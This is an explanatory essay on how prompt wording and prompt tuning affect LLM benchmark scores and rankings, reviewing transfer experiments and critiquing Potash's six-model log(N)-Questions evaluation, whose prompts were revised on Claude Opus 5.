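On a set of mathematics problems, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with or without a judge. The judge's verdicts agreed closely with those of human markers, and on ARC-Challenge a GPT-4o-mini judge gave nearly the same results.

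Some results in the older studies support this argument. When Sclar and colleagues required the reply to begin with the exact answer, the median spread between formats rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. When a format lowered accuracy, it was often because the model no longer gave any of the permitted answers. On one of their tasks, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% under likelihood scoring, but lowered it from 61% to 33% under exact matching. These opposite effects are unlikely to reflect how well the model understood the task. Mizrahi and colleagues also scored their BIG-bench tasks by exact matching, and they suspected an error in LMentry's official scoring script for one task.

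But better scoring doesn't remove all the sensitivity. On GPQA, the four open models still had a rank correlation of only 0.50. For each benchmark, human markers, who can't be misled by formatting in this way, checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. The answer was right under some templates and wrong under others for 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those on GPQA.

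The experiment also changed two things at once. The model never writes an answer under likelihood scoring, so part of the improvement may come from letting it write one rather than from more lenient marking.

Rankings are also more stable when the models' scores are far apart. Adding the three commercial models raised the GPQA correlation from 0.50 to 0.90, although the four open models' results were unchanged. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1 averaged 82.6% and Ministral 83.5% when scored by the judge, and each varied by about 1 point between templates. At r = 0.3, choosing the best of ten templates for Llama-3.1 would shift the gap by about 1.1 points, slightly more than Ministral's 0.9-point lead.

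A judge also has its own prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared pairs of answers to ten questions, twenty times each, under two equivalent sets of instructions. The preferred answer changed with the instructions in 5 of the 20 judge-question combinations.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked whether such changes reorder the models being judged. One judge scored four models under five wordings of its instructions, on 100 samples per task. Agreement between the resulting rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, depended heavily on the task:

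| What the judge scored | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Everyday dialogue | 1.00 |
| Conversation on set topics | 0.83 |
| Dialogue in a persona | 0.80 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.64 |
| Correctness of answers about a text | 0.18 |

On the last task, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model anywhere from first to fourth. This is surprising because correctness is the most objective of these criteria. In the team's wider tests, judges' individual scores were also more consistent across wordings for correctness than for open-ended replies (0.47 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The rankings probably shifted because the four models were nearly tied on correctness, so small changes could reorder them. Each tau is also rather coarse, since four models make only six pairs. The questions put to the four models were worded the same throughout, so these reversals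 add to any that the evaluator's own template causes.

### Tests with no right answer

Benchmarks for social bias often have no correct answer to check, so a more forgiving parser can't solve the problem. *BiAxisBias* (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, a two-way choice about each of 200 statements, in five equivalent wordings. In 17% of cases, a model changed its choice at least once. Some of these changes are ordinary randomness. In a fairer comparison, choices changed in 10.5% of cases across three different wordings and in 6.3% across three repeats of the same wording.

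Changing the wording moved each model's overall bias score by 5 to 14 points, but the ranking was mostly stable. The wording whose ranking differed most from the overall ranking had a tau of 0.71 with it. That wording reversed 4 of the 28 model pairs, mostly in the middle of the table, and moved no model more than two places.

*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports a much more serious problem, with superficial choices in the prompt accounting for most of the variation in fairness scores and severely disrupting model rankings. For GLM 4.7 Flash, the most biased score within one category of questions was 57 times the least biased, and in several categories the direction of the bias flipped. That ratio exaggerates the problem if the smallest score is close to zero, and the direction flips easily when a model has very little bias, so the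 disrupted rankings are the more worrying result.

Changing the form of the question has a larger effect than rephrasing it. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models about demographic groups one at a time, then made them choose between two groups. One test asked whether a man or a woman had probably written a toxic comment. Scores ranged from 0 (even-handed) to 1 (always favouring the same answer). Qwen3-30B was the least skewed of ten models when asked about each group separately, at 0.15, but among the most skewed when it had to choose, at 0.97. Qwen3.5-27B rose only from 0.35 to 0.45 and became the least skewed. A researcher could easily change "is it likely that a woman wrote this?" to "which of these two people wrote this?" during a pilot, and that would reorder the models.

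To test plain rephrasing, Marcuzzi and colleagues ran 54 prompt variants on three small open models. Asking the models to reason step by step made their scores more consistent across variants, but it also increased the measured bias when they had to choose between groups. The study doesn't report how the models ranked under each variant.

A change of prompt can also reorder reward models, which score other models' replies during training. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a template with a proper task instruction changed InternLM2-7B's score on a stereotype test from 0.37 to −0.22 and ArmoRM-8B's from −0.17 to 0.03, which reversed their order. The other three models' scores changed by at most 0.10.

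Wording can even affect the comparison between a model and a compressed copy of itself. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) used five prompts to test models compressed by storing their weights at lower precision. For many of these models, compression appeared to increase biased answers or abstentions under some prompts and reduce them under others. One small model, SmolLM2 1.7B, gave fewer biased answers after compression under all five prompts, but the drop ranged from 3 to 32 points.

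### Has sensitivity shrunk in newer models?

Larger models have not always been less sensitive to prompt wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 results for the Llama-2 chat models, where the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly, from 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter version to 15.6 for the 70-billion one. The largest model's scores on its best and worst prompts differed by 45 points.

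The strongest recent models are much less sensitive to wording on some tasks. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) presented the same clinical cases in four documentation styles to models that read both text and images. In the setting with several patient histories, agreement across the four styles (where 1 is perfect) was 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.95 for GPT-5, while weaker open models often changed their answers.

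Reasoning may make models less sensitive to prompt wording, though the evidence is mixed. In the study of article ratings, two reasoning models varied little across the 58 prompts. DeepSeek R1's match with the human expert ranged from 0.19 to 0.26, and Qwen3's from 0.21 to 0.33. Llama 4 Scout, which does not reason before it answers, ranged from 0.03 to 0.40. But Magistral, also a reasoning model, ranged from 0.01 to 0.21.

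Smaller current models still change a fair number of answers when the prompt is reworded. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Under three rewordings, 84% to 89% of the labels matched the originals.

Wording can also change whether a model answers at all. *Seeing Is Locating* (November 2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to rate places on subjective qualities, including how intelligent their inhabitants are. With the original template, the model refused 10% of the intelligence questions when places were given as coordinates. With the rating scale reversed, so that 0 meant the highest level, it refused 61%. A benchmark that counts refusals as failures, or drops them, would give the same model very different scores under the two wordings.

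Repeating a prompt won't necessarily reveal that a model is sensitive to wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked the top 20 genes from a borderline set. Some gave very stable lists when the same prompt was repeated, but a substantially different list after a small change in wording.

These newer studies use different tasks and wordings from the older ones, so they can't show how fast sensitivity to wording has fallen. They suggest that it is now small for the best models on some tasks with clear answers, but still considerable for ratings, refusals and bias scores. If the standard deviation across wordings fell from 3 points to 1 for both models and r stayed at 0.3, tuning the prompt on one of them would shift the gap between them by about 1.1 points instead of 3.2. None of these newer studies reports r for the latest frontier models, so it is unclear whether it has stayed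 at 0.3.

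## Does a prompt tuned on one model help or hurt the others?

Several research teams have tuned a prompt on one model and then tested it, unchanged, on others. Most were developing prompt optimisers, programs that search automatically for a better prompt, and wanted to know how widely the resulting prompts would work. An evaluator who tunes a prompt on one model and then uses it to compare several does much the same thing, so these prompt transfer experiments are the closest there is to a direct test of the bias.

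The results fit in a transfer matrix. Each row is the model used to tune a prompt, each column is a model tested with that prompt, and the diagonal shows each model's results with the prompt tuned on it.

*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, the grammar correction study, includes a small test of this question. Claude Opus 4.6, guided by a researcher, started from the same prompt and tuned it separately for each model. The scores combine precision (the share of a model's edits that are right) and recall (the share of errors it corrects), with more weight on precision.

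| Prompt tuned on | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | 55.80 | 57.56 | 55.23 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | **57.40** | 58.04 | 58.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.97 | **59.47** | 58.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.13 | 58.36 | **59.04** |

Each model does best with its own prompt, and which model scores higher depends on the prompt they share. Claude leads Gemini by 1.25 points if both use Claude's prompt and trails by 0.68 if both use Gemini's.

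The own-prompt advantage comes from comparing scores within a column. Claude scores 1.11 points higher with its own prompt than with Gemini's, and Gemini scores 0.82 higher with its own than with Claude's. These add up to 1.93, which is exactly how far the gap between them moves when the evaluator switches from one prompt to the other. This is always true. If S(i, j) is the score of model j with the prompt tuned on model i, then

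[S(A, A) − S(A, B)] − [S(B, A) − S(B, B)] = [S(A, A) − S(B, A)] + [S(B, B) − S(A, B)]

The left side is the change in A's lead, and the right side is A's own-prompt advantage plus B's.

GPT scores 1.9 points higher with its own prompt than it does on average with the other two models' prompts. The same advantage is 1.3 points for Claude and 0.8 for Gemini. These figures are probably a little high. Each score comes from a single run on the same 4,384 sentences that the team had used to choose among about a hundred candidate prompts per model, so luck inflates each model's score with its own prompt.

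A correction for one model can also harm another, as the prompt tuned on Gemini did. With the starting prompt, Gemini edited too freely. It corrected 53% of the errors (its recall), but only 56% of its edits were right (its precision). The tuned prompt listed what to leave alone, which raised Gemini's precision to 65% but lowered its recall to 42%. GPT-4.1-mini was already more cautious, with a recall of 42%. The Gemini prompt lowered GPT-4.1-mini's recall to 32% and raised its precision by only 5 points, so its overall score fell.

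With the same prompt, recall dropped to 7% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model. Batch size may explain part of the drop, because Qwen received fifteen sentences at a time with this prompt and only five with its own.

### Eight models on chess puzzles

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran a larger experiment with 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, using half for tuning and the other 559 for testing. The model receives a position as text, with a list of the legal moves, and picks a move. Each puzzle requires up to five moves, and the model earns credit only if it gets all of them right.

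All eight models began with the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The team then ran each of six optimisers three times on every model. BootstrapFewShot and BootstrapRandomSearch add worked examples to the prompt, COPRO rewrites the instructions, and GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA can do both. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a ninth and stronger model, proposed changes for the optimisers that needed a model to do so. The table gives the share of test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs, with the best optimiser for each model.

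| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90% | 32.74% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72% | no improvement | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30% | 33.87% | 7.57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49% | 16.28% | 1.79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63% | 12.28% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47% | 10.44% | 1.97 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27% | 9.30% | 2.03 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84% | 5.90% | 0.06 |

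Flash Lite started third, more than five points behind the leaders, and finished first. The rest of the order did not change. Only Flash Lite, DeepSeek, Qwen and Jev improved by statistically significant amounts. The smaller gains may well be luck, since the table shows whichever of up to six optimisers scored best on the test puzzles. In 21 of the 141 optimisation runs, the search found nothing better than the starting sentence.

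In that ranking, every model has its own prompt. To test the effect of sharing prompts, Lesort and colleagues took one tuned prompt from each model except Luna, whose best prompt was the starting one, and tried it on the seven other models. In 31 of these 49 pairs, the receiving model scored higher than it had with the starting prompt. It scored lower in 16 and the same in 2.

The count depends a good deal on Jev's prompt, which helped all seven other models, by between 0.18 points (a single puzzle) and 3.10 points. Among the pairs that don't use it, 24 improved and 16 got worse. Flash Lite's prompt, which had produced the largest gain for its own model, hurt five of the seven others.

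An evaluator who developed a template on Flash Lite and shared it would therefore have widened Flash Lite's margin over those five models by more than Flash Lite's own gain. Sharing Jev's prompt would have shifted the gap between Jev and DeepSeek in DeepSeek's favour, because DeepSeek gained 3.10 points and Jev gained an average of 2.03. DeepSeek also scored higher with Jev's prompt (17.59%) than with its own best optimiser, an own-prompt advantage of −1.3 points.

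The team chose which prompts to transfer by their scores on the 559 test puzzles, then measured transfer on the same puzzles. Luck therefore exaggerates each model's gain from its own prompt more than other models' gains from that prompt. This bias can't easily explain why Flash Lite's prompt made other models worse.

Worked examples may explain some of that. All four optimisers that significantly helped Flash Lite add examples, each a position followed by a bare move. BootstrapFewShot, which adds nothing else, raised Flash Lite's score from 26.3% to 32.4% but cut Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%. With the starting prompt, Flash Lite answers in about 14 tokens (word fragments), while Luna produces about 1,500. Examples that show only the move may help a model that answers immediately but hurt one that works through the position first, though nobody has tested this explanation.

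A shared prompt can also help every model and still favour the one it was tuned on. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a prompt tuned on a mid-sized Flash model raised the larger Pro model's score on a bracket-matching task from 72.5% to 80%, while Flash reached 91% with the same prompt. The paper notes that a prompt tuned for Pro could probably do better, so some of Flash's 11-point lead may be due to the tuning.

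### How large is the own-prompt advantage?

The largest matrix of prompts and models gives the least encouraging results on transfer. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tuned a separate system prompt for each of eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The task was the third and hardest round of ANLI, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. They tuned each prompt with 20 steps of GEPA on development items, then tested it on all eleven models with 400 test items.

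When models used prompts tuned on other models (the 110 off-diagonal cells of the matrix), accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points from the original prompt. If tuning didn't lower the average accuracy of models using their own tuned prompts, then models scored at least 1.4 points higher on average with their own prompts than with those tuned on other models. The matrix was also asymmetric, so a prompt tuned on one model could help a second model even when the second model's prompt hurt the first.

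Recipients gave the same answer as before on about 90% of items. With so few changes among 400 items, the result for a single pair has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, so the average across pairs is more informative. When two models received the same new prompt, the shifts in their confidence on individual items were only weakly related (average r² of 0.09), which means the same rewording mostly affected different questions in different models.

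Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) give a cleaner estimate in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* because they scored both kinds of prompt on held-out items. They ran four small models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families with reasoning on and off, and collected the items where this changed whether the answer was right. They used GPT-5.4-mini to explain each case and GPT-5.4 to condense the explanations into short advice, about 56 tokens longer than the original instructions. They then used separate items to pick one of three candidate prompts, and tested it with reasoning off.

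| Task | Gain with own prompt | Gain with another model's | Own-prompt advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a program will crash, and how | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Write a program | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Work out a program's input | 3.5 | −0.7 | 4.2 |
| Work out a program's output | 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| All evaluations | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

On average, a model benefited 37% as much from a prompt tuned on another model as from one tuned on itself. In the earlier formula for choosing the best of several prompts, this fraction equals r when two models are equally sensitive to wording, so the result fits the correlations of about 0.3 found by rewording prompts. However, other models kept about three quarters of the gain on the first two tasks and did slightly worse on the other two, so an evaluator can't assume that a value of r measured on one task will hold on another.

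The figure is similar for image tasks. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B with prompts tuned on three other vision-language models, averaging over eight sets of questions about medical scans, charts and photographs. The prompt tuned on Qwen3.5-4B itself scored 75.0%, 1.9 to 3.5 points more than the other three. Those three still beat a prompt that a rival optimiser had tuned on Qwen3.5-4B, so the quality of the search can matter as much as the model used in it.

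In *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues tuned prompts on cheap models and gave them to more expensive ones. In 36 of 48 comparisons, the expensive model did at least as well with the cheap model's prompt as with the one tuned on the expensive model itself. At first glance, this suggests that a model gains no advantage from a prompt tuned on it.

But the two prompts also had different writers. A strong model proposed the changes in the cheap search, whereas each expensive model revised its own prompt. To separate the effect of the writer from that of the model the prompt was tuned on, the team tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on an instruction-following benchmark. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote both prompts, Haiku scored 56.0% with the one tuned on itself and 54.6% with the one tuned on GPT-4.1-nano, an own-prompt advantage of 1.4 points. When Haiku wrote both, the scores were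 47.1% and 39.5%, an advantage of 7.6 points, though these scores varied by several points from run to run. Using the stronger writer raised Haiku's scores by 9 to 15 points, easily enough to hide an own-prompt advantage of one or two points.

Most of these estimates lie between 1 and 4 points, enough to reverse a small difference between models but not a large one. They may overstate the effect of a few manual edits, because optimisers search much more extensively. A single GEPA run in the chess study used about 3,400 evaluations. By the earlier formula, choosing the best of 5 candidate prompts would produce a little under half the own-prompt advantage of choosing the best of 100. The fraction would be larger if the first few edits fix faults that affect only the development model.

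### Which prompts carry over?

Whether a tuned prompt helps another model seems to depend more on what the edits change than on how much they help the first model. *APO-DD* (2026) studied a task in which the model sorts the messages of a busy group chat into separate conversations. Its optimiser tuned prompts on Qwen3.5-9B by changing either the task instructions or how the prompt laid out and explained the chat. Both kinds of edit helped Qwen. On Gemma-4-12B, the new instructions mostly still helped, but most of the new layouts did worse than the starting prompt.

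Faisal and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the split between their coding tasks. Any model can follow advice such as checking whether an operation is valid for the given type of data, but advice that depends on how one model approaches a problem is harder to reuse. They didn't test this explanation separately, and instructions about the task can also reflect one model's weakness, as Gemini's list of things to leave alone did in the grammar study.

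Explicit prompts may also transfer better than brief ones. The prompts that Oved and colleagues tuned on cheap models were typically 29% longer than those tuned on expensive ones and contained more direct instructions. They suggest that a weak model fails wherever an instruction is ambiguous, so the writer spells everything out, and a stronger model can easily follow the result. The success of Jev's chess prompt fits this explanation, since Jev was among the weakest players. But the prompts tuned on cheap models usually had a stronger writer too, which could explain the extra detail equally well.

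In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) started with worked examples of how to break a programming request into numbered logical conditions. For each of six open models, an algorithm deleted pieces of the examples as long as the model's output on two test requests stayed the same. It removed 65% of the characters on average. The team then ran each shortened prompt ten times on each of the other five models.

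One model's shortened prompt often worked on another. In 22 of 30 pairs, the receiving model produced output in the right form, and a more random sampling setting raised this to 28. Eight of the 22 matched the full prompt's results exactly. One model, Qwen-2.5-72B, scored 90.8% with its own shortened prompt and 100% with those from three other models.

These results are less reassuring than they seem from the counts. The average accuracy of 78% covers only the 22 pairs that worked. If the eight failures count as zero, it falls to 57%, while four of the six models scored 100% with their own shortened prompt. Counting failures as zero gives 70% with the more random setting. These percentages can't be compared with the own-prompt advantages above, because the experiment measured whether a model reproduced its earlier output on two requests, not how well it did on a benchmark.

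With random sampling turned off, the algorithm cut the examples to the 63 tokens Qwen-2.5-32B needed, and no other model could use them. With the more random setting, it kept 97 tokens, and the other five models averaged 93% with them. Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that heavy cutting removes material the first model can do without but others need. An evaluator who deletes a sentence because the development model ignores it takes the same risk.

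Similarity between two models is a poor predictor of whether a prompt tuned on one will help the other. Gemma-4-E4B and the smaller Gemma-4-E2B belong to the same family and tend to fail on the same items. Yet in the advisory-prompt experiment, prompts tuned on E4B raised E2B's score by 4.2 points on average, while prompts tuned on E2B lowered E4B's by 2.4. Across all pairs of models, the overlap in failures had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the gain from transferring a prompt.

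Borrowed advice also fixed 47% of the items that only the recipient had failed, but 21% of those that both models had failed. Some of that difference is probably chance, because each model answered only once, with random sampling, and a failure on an easy item may disappear on a second try. The rest could be explained by the items that both models failed being harder. Two models can also get the same item wrong for different reasons, so a sentence that corrects one model's mistake may not help the other.

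## What does a documented case show?

The transfer experiments used deliberately tuned prompts. Potash's comparison of six models shows the same problem in ordinary evaluation work, and he describes his pilot in enough detail for readers to check his reasoning.

The models played a game called log(N)-Questions. One copy of a model, the questioner, sees the opening paragraphs of N Wikipedia articles and must identify the target paragraph. A second copy, the answerer, sees only the target. The questioner asks exactly log₂ N yes/no questions, so 16 paragraphs allow four questions and 1,024 allow ten. The answerer replies to each with one word, and the questioner then names a paragraph. If every question splits the remaining candidates in half and every answer is right, the questioner wins. A single wrong answer rules out the target, and the questioner has no way to detect the error. *Playing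 log(N)-Questions over Sentences* (Potash and Suleman, 2019) introduced the game with two agents trained together. The new version uses general-purpose models with no training in the game.

Each of the six models played 68 games, four with 4 paragraphs and eight at each of eight larger sizes. All six had the same targets and almost the same documents. Three of the models also judged the answers. The last column averages the counts from judges other than the model itself.

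| Model | Games won | "Yes" to the opening question | Games with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 56 | 49% | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55 | 41% | 5.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 34% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 49% | 13.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | 44% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 22% | 32.7 |

Opus 5 did significantly worse than every other model. Among the other five, only the difference between Kimi and GLM was significant, and just barely (p = 0.049).

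### Four revisions

The first draft told the answerer to reply "on the basis of the document alone". In one pilot game, the target was a paragraph about Vocento, a Spanish media group, and Opus answered "No" when asked whether the subject was associated with a country in Europe. This followed the instruction, since the paragraph doesn't mention that Spain is in Europe. Across 24 calls with this wording, 21% of the answers were "Yes", although evenly split questions should produce about half. Potash rewrote the instruction to allow ordinary world knowledge and added the step from Spain to Europe as a worked example.

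He had also turned off the answerer's reasoning to save money. One reply began with "No", then included the statement that the document was about biathlon, a winter sport, and ended with "Yes". He then turned reasoning back on.

The third revision banned the questioner from using "rather than". Opus had been asking questions of the form "is it X rather than Y", where Y applied only to another candidate. The answerer couldn't see that candidate and answered "No". Opus then asked about a paragraph on leadership styles and added "as opposed to equipment or machinery", so the fourth revision banned every kind of contrast and told the answerer to ignore any that remained. Potash then froze the prompts, before any of the reported runs.

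### Instruction errors or one model's habits?

Potash counts two of the four revisions as corrections of defects in his own instructions. One defect was the ban on world knowledge, and the other was a questioner prompt that allowed contrasts.

He is right about the ban on world knowledge, because any model that followed it would have answered "No" about Vocento. Opus may have followed it more strictly than the other models would have. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, a guide for developers, warns that the model may take an instruction such as "be conservative" literally when it reviews code. If Opus also took the ban literally, the faulty wording hurt it most and the correction helped it most.

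Contrasts are harder to classify. A prompt that allows them causes problems only if a model uses them, and the pilot showed only that Opus does. The ban may have had no effect on models that rarely ask questions with contrasts.

Turning off reasoning was the evaluator's choice, so restoring it corrected a mistake in the setup. The reply that prompted the change does look like a habit of Opus, which Anthropic says narrates corrections to its earlier statements more than previous models did. But restoring reasoning may have helped some of the other models more than it helped Opus. The answerer ran at medium effort. At that setting, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude might skip reasoning on simple queries, and a yes/no question about one short paragraph is simple. GLM's reasoning can only be on or off, and Kimi has no such control, so both may have reasoned about questions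 that Opus answered immediately. The effect was probably small, because answerers averaged fewer than 50 tokens per reply in the largest games, though one or two models could have reasoned a good deal more than that average suggests.

### The argument from the direction of the bias

Potash argues that tuning the prompts on Opus should, if anything, have helped Opus. Opus still finished last, so by his argument the bias can't have produced his main result. If he is right, Opus would have finished at least as far behind with a neutral prompt.

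The argument holds only if the revisions helped Opus at least as much as they helped the other models. If they added five wins to Opus's total and ten to each other model's, tuning the prompt on Opus would have raised its score but made it look worse relative to the others.

Most of the evidence on prompt transfer, including the matrix from Chlenski and colleagues, supports the assumption that a prompt helps the model it was tuned on more than it helps other models. But the chess prompt that Lesort and colleagues tuned on Jev helped DeepSeek more than it helped Jev.

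The revisions probably helped Opus, since the original instruction was plainly wrong, but nobody has measured by how much. The only check Potash reports after a revision found no contrasts in 12 sampled questions. By a rough comparison from his figures, Opus's answerer said "Yes" to about 33% of all questions in the reported games, up from 21% in the pilot. With only 24 pilot calls, that difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2).

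The argument also covers only the gap between Opus and the other five models. It can't show whether the prompts favoured Kimi over GLM, for example. Potash acknowledges that he can't rule out that prompts shaped around one model's quirks fit the other five "better or worse" than neutral prompts would.

Even a small effect of this kind could matter, because errors compound over a game. If a wording raised the chance that a round goes right from 95% to 97%, the chance that every round goes right in a game of average length (6.24 rounds) would rise from 73% to 83%. Over 68 games, that would add about seven wins, and only eleven wins separate first place from fifth.

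### What the wrong "No" answers add

All three judges marked 34 of Opus's answers under the frozen prompt as wrong, and 32 of those were "No". Most concerned something stated in the paragraph's first sentence. Opus answered "No" when asked whether someone described as an American actress was a woman. In seven games it denied that a person was an individual human being. It made these errors even though the prompt included the instruction "do not fall back on No when uncertain", which isn't in Potash's list of revisions.

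A continued refusal to use world knowledge doesn't explain why Opus finished last, because these errors were on questions that needed none.

Potash also treats Opus's high error rate as support for his defence: he had corrected the wording to suit Opus, and Opus still made the most mistakes. But he also concludes that strict reliance on the document doesn't explain these mistakes. They therefore can't show how much Opus gained from permission to go beyond the document. They are also compatible with the opposite of his assumption. If the instruction about "No" had little effect on Opus but worked on the other models, it widened the gap. Some of the others may have needed it, because Potash sees a weaker pull towards "No" in all six. (The "Yes" rates alone are poor evidence of this. Grok's was only 34%, but the judges found hardly any wrong answers, so it had probably just asked narrow questions.)

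The answerer made enough errors to explain most of Opus's deficit. At least 23 of Opus's 40 losses included a wrong answer, and Opus needed 17 more wins to match GLM. Three of the four revisions changed the answerer's instructions or settings, so Opus's last place depends heavily on the part of the setup that the pilot shaped.

Even so, the prompt would need an unusually large effect to explain the whole gap. Based on the judges' counts, Opus answered correctly in about 90.0% of rounds and GLM in about 97.6%. That 7.6-point gap is well above the 1 to 4 points that most transfer experiments found for the own-prompt advantage, and the bias would have to run against Opus, the development model. Opus's last place under this kind of prompt is therefore fairly secure, but the order of the other five models isn't.

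It is less clear whether the "No" errors come from a general weakness in Opus or from this particular task. Potash suggests testing the answerer outside the game by giving it single paragraphs and questions that the text answers, with "Yes" correct for half the questions and "No" for the other half. That could show whether the bias comes from the framing of the task, the one-word reply or the model itself.

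### Details that don't fit together

Potash explains the 21% "Yes" rate in two ways. When describing the revisions, he attributes it to the ban on world knowledge and says the biathlon reply led him to restore reasoning. When discussing limitations, he says the 21% led him to restore reasoning and that the Vocento answer alone prompted the change on world knowledge. The difference matters because a faulty instruction would mislead any model that obeyed it, whereas turning off reasoning could affect some models much more than others. If both faults were present during those 24 calls, as the order of the revisions suggests, the 21% doesn't show how much each contributed.

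The Vocento paragraph also appears among the errors made under the frozen prompt. Opus answered "No" to "Is the subject Spanish?", although the paragraph opens by describing Vocento as a Spanish mass media group. This question differs from the one in the pilot game. Vocento was therefore both a pilot item and a reported one, and the frozen prompt gave all six models a worked example based on it, though Opus still made the error. The direct effect is at most one game in 68 per model, because no target appears twice. But the reported items weren't fully held out, and Potash acknowledges that he may have overfitted the prompts to a document that came up several times in the pilot.

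Potash kept the prompts frozen but changed the settings for one model, Gemini, after its first run. In that run, Gemini played all 68 games at high effort and often used up its output limit before it finished a reply. Potash's program didn't recognise the label that Google's system puts on a truncated reply, so it took sentences from the unfinished reasoning, including "How many of those are there?", and played them as moves. This corrupted 33 games, including all eight with 1,024 paragraphs, and Gemini lost all eight. Potash discarded the run, which had cost about $47, corrected the program and lowered Gemini's effort to medium. Gemini then won six of the eight games with 1,024 paragraphs.

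He was right to discard the corrupted run. But he chose the new setting for one model after seeing its full results, and he reports no such change for any other model. He says that each model ran at its own maximum effort, yet the questioner ran at high effort, and Anthropic lists two higher levels for Claude. The six extra wins raised Gemini's win rate by 9 percentage points. Some of them might have come from the corrected program alone, so the benefit of lower effort is unknown.

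Potash says that every pilot game used Opus, but his list of costs includes two discarded pilot games with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those two games may have been technical trials that had no influence on the prompts.

### A re-run that would settle it

Potash's remedy is to develop the prompts on a model outside the comparison. Opus's mistakes would then no longer shape the wording, although the outside model could still resemble some of the six more than others. DeepSeek V4-Pro would be a natural choice. The evaluator would start from the first draft, revise it using only DeepSeek's games, and run all six models with both the old and new prompts, keeping each model's settings the same. If Opus fell further behind with the new prompts, Potash's defence would be right, but if it caught up, that would mean the old prompts had put it at a disadvantage.

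Another 68 games per model would be too few to measure this well. If win rates were near 50%, the change in the gap between two models' win rates would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, or somewhat less if both sets of games used the same targets.

Testing the answerer alone would be more precise and take much less compute. The released logs contain about 2,500 questions with their targets. Each model could answer all of them under both versions of the answerer's prompt, and people could check the disputed answers. The standard error for the change in the accuracy gap between models would be about 1 point. The test would need roughly as much input text as eight games with 1,024 paragraphs, because the answerer reads only one paragraph at a time. It would show whether the revised answerer instructions favoured or hurt Opus. The ban on contrasts also affects how the questioner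 words its questions, and testing that effect would still require full games.

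## Why give every model the same prompt?

Potash gave all six models the same prompts, as evaluators commonly do. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) set out many of the good reasons for doing so in 2022, when it launched HELM, a large public benchmark.

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) wanted to compare 30 models whose published evaluations had little overlap. On average, a model had published results for only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tasks, and the original papers on Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model didn't share a single dataset. Even when developers used the same dataset, some fine-tuned their model for it and others only prompted theirs.

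The HELM team gave every model the same instructions and up to five worked examples. They argued that the prompting had to stay constant because they were testing the model itself, not a system built around it for one task. They kept the prompts simple to encourage developers to build models that respond to plain language and don't need "model-specific incantations". *CALM* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for social bias, adopted HELM's prompt structure and summarised the argument that tailoring a prompt to each model may get the best out of it but makes a controlled comparison difficult.

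The same problem came up with HELM's later leaderboards. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, complained that developers often used inconsistent methods to produce their MMLU scores. In 2025, Stanford CRFM found that developers had used different versions of the same long-document tests, including one internal to Google.

HELM standardized its prompts across models, but changed the standard format over time. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) included no worked examples in its prompts, because all its models were trained to follow instructions and didn't need any. HELM no longer adds results to its leaderboards, and according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained it on a best-effort basis since June 1, 2026.

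### Same text, different treatment

If each model gets its own prompt, one model might score higher because its prompt was better. A shared prompt rules out that explanation, but evaluators also control things other than the prompt's text.

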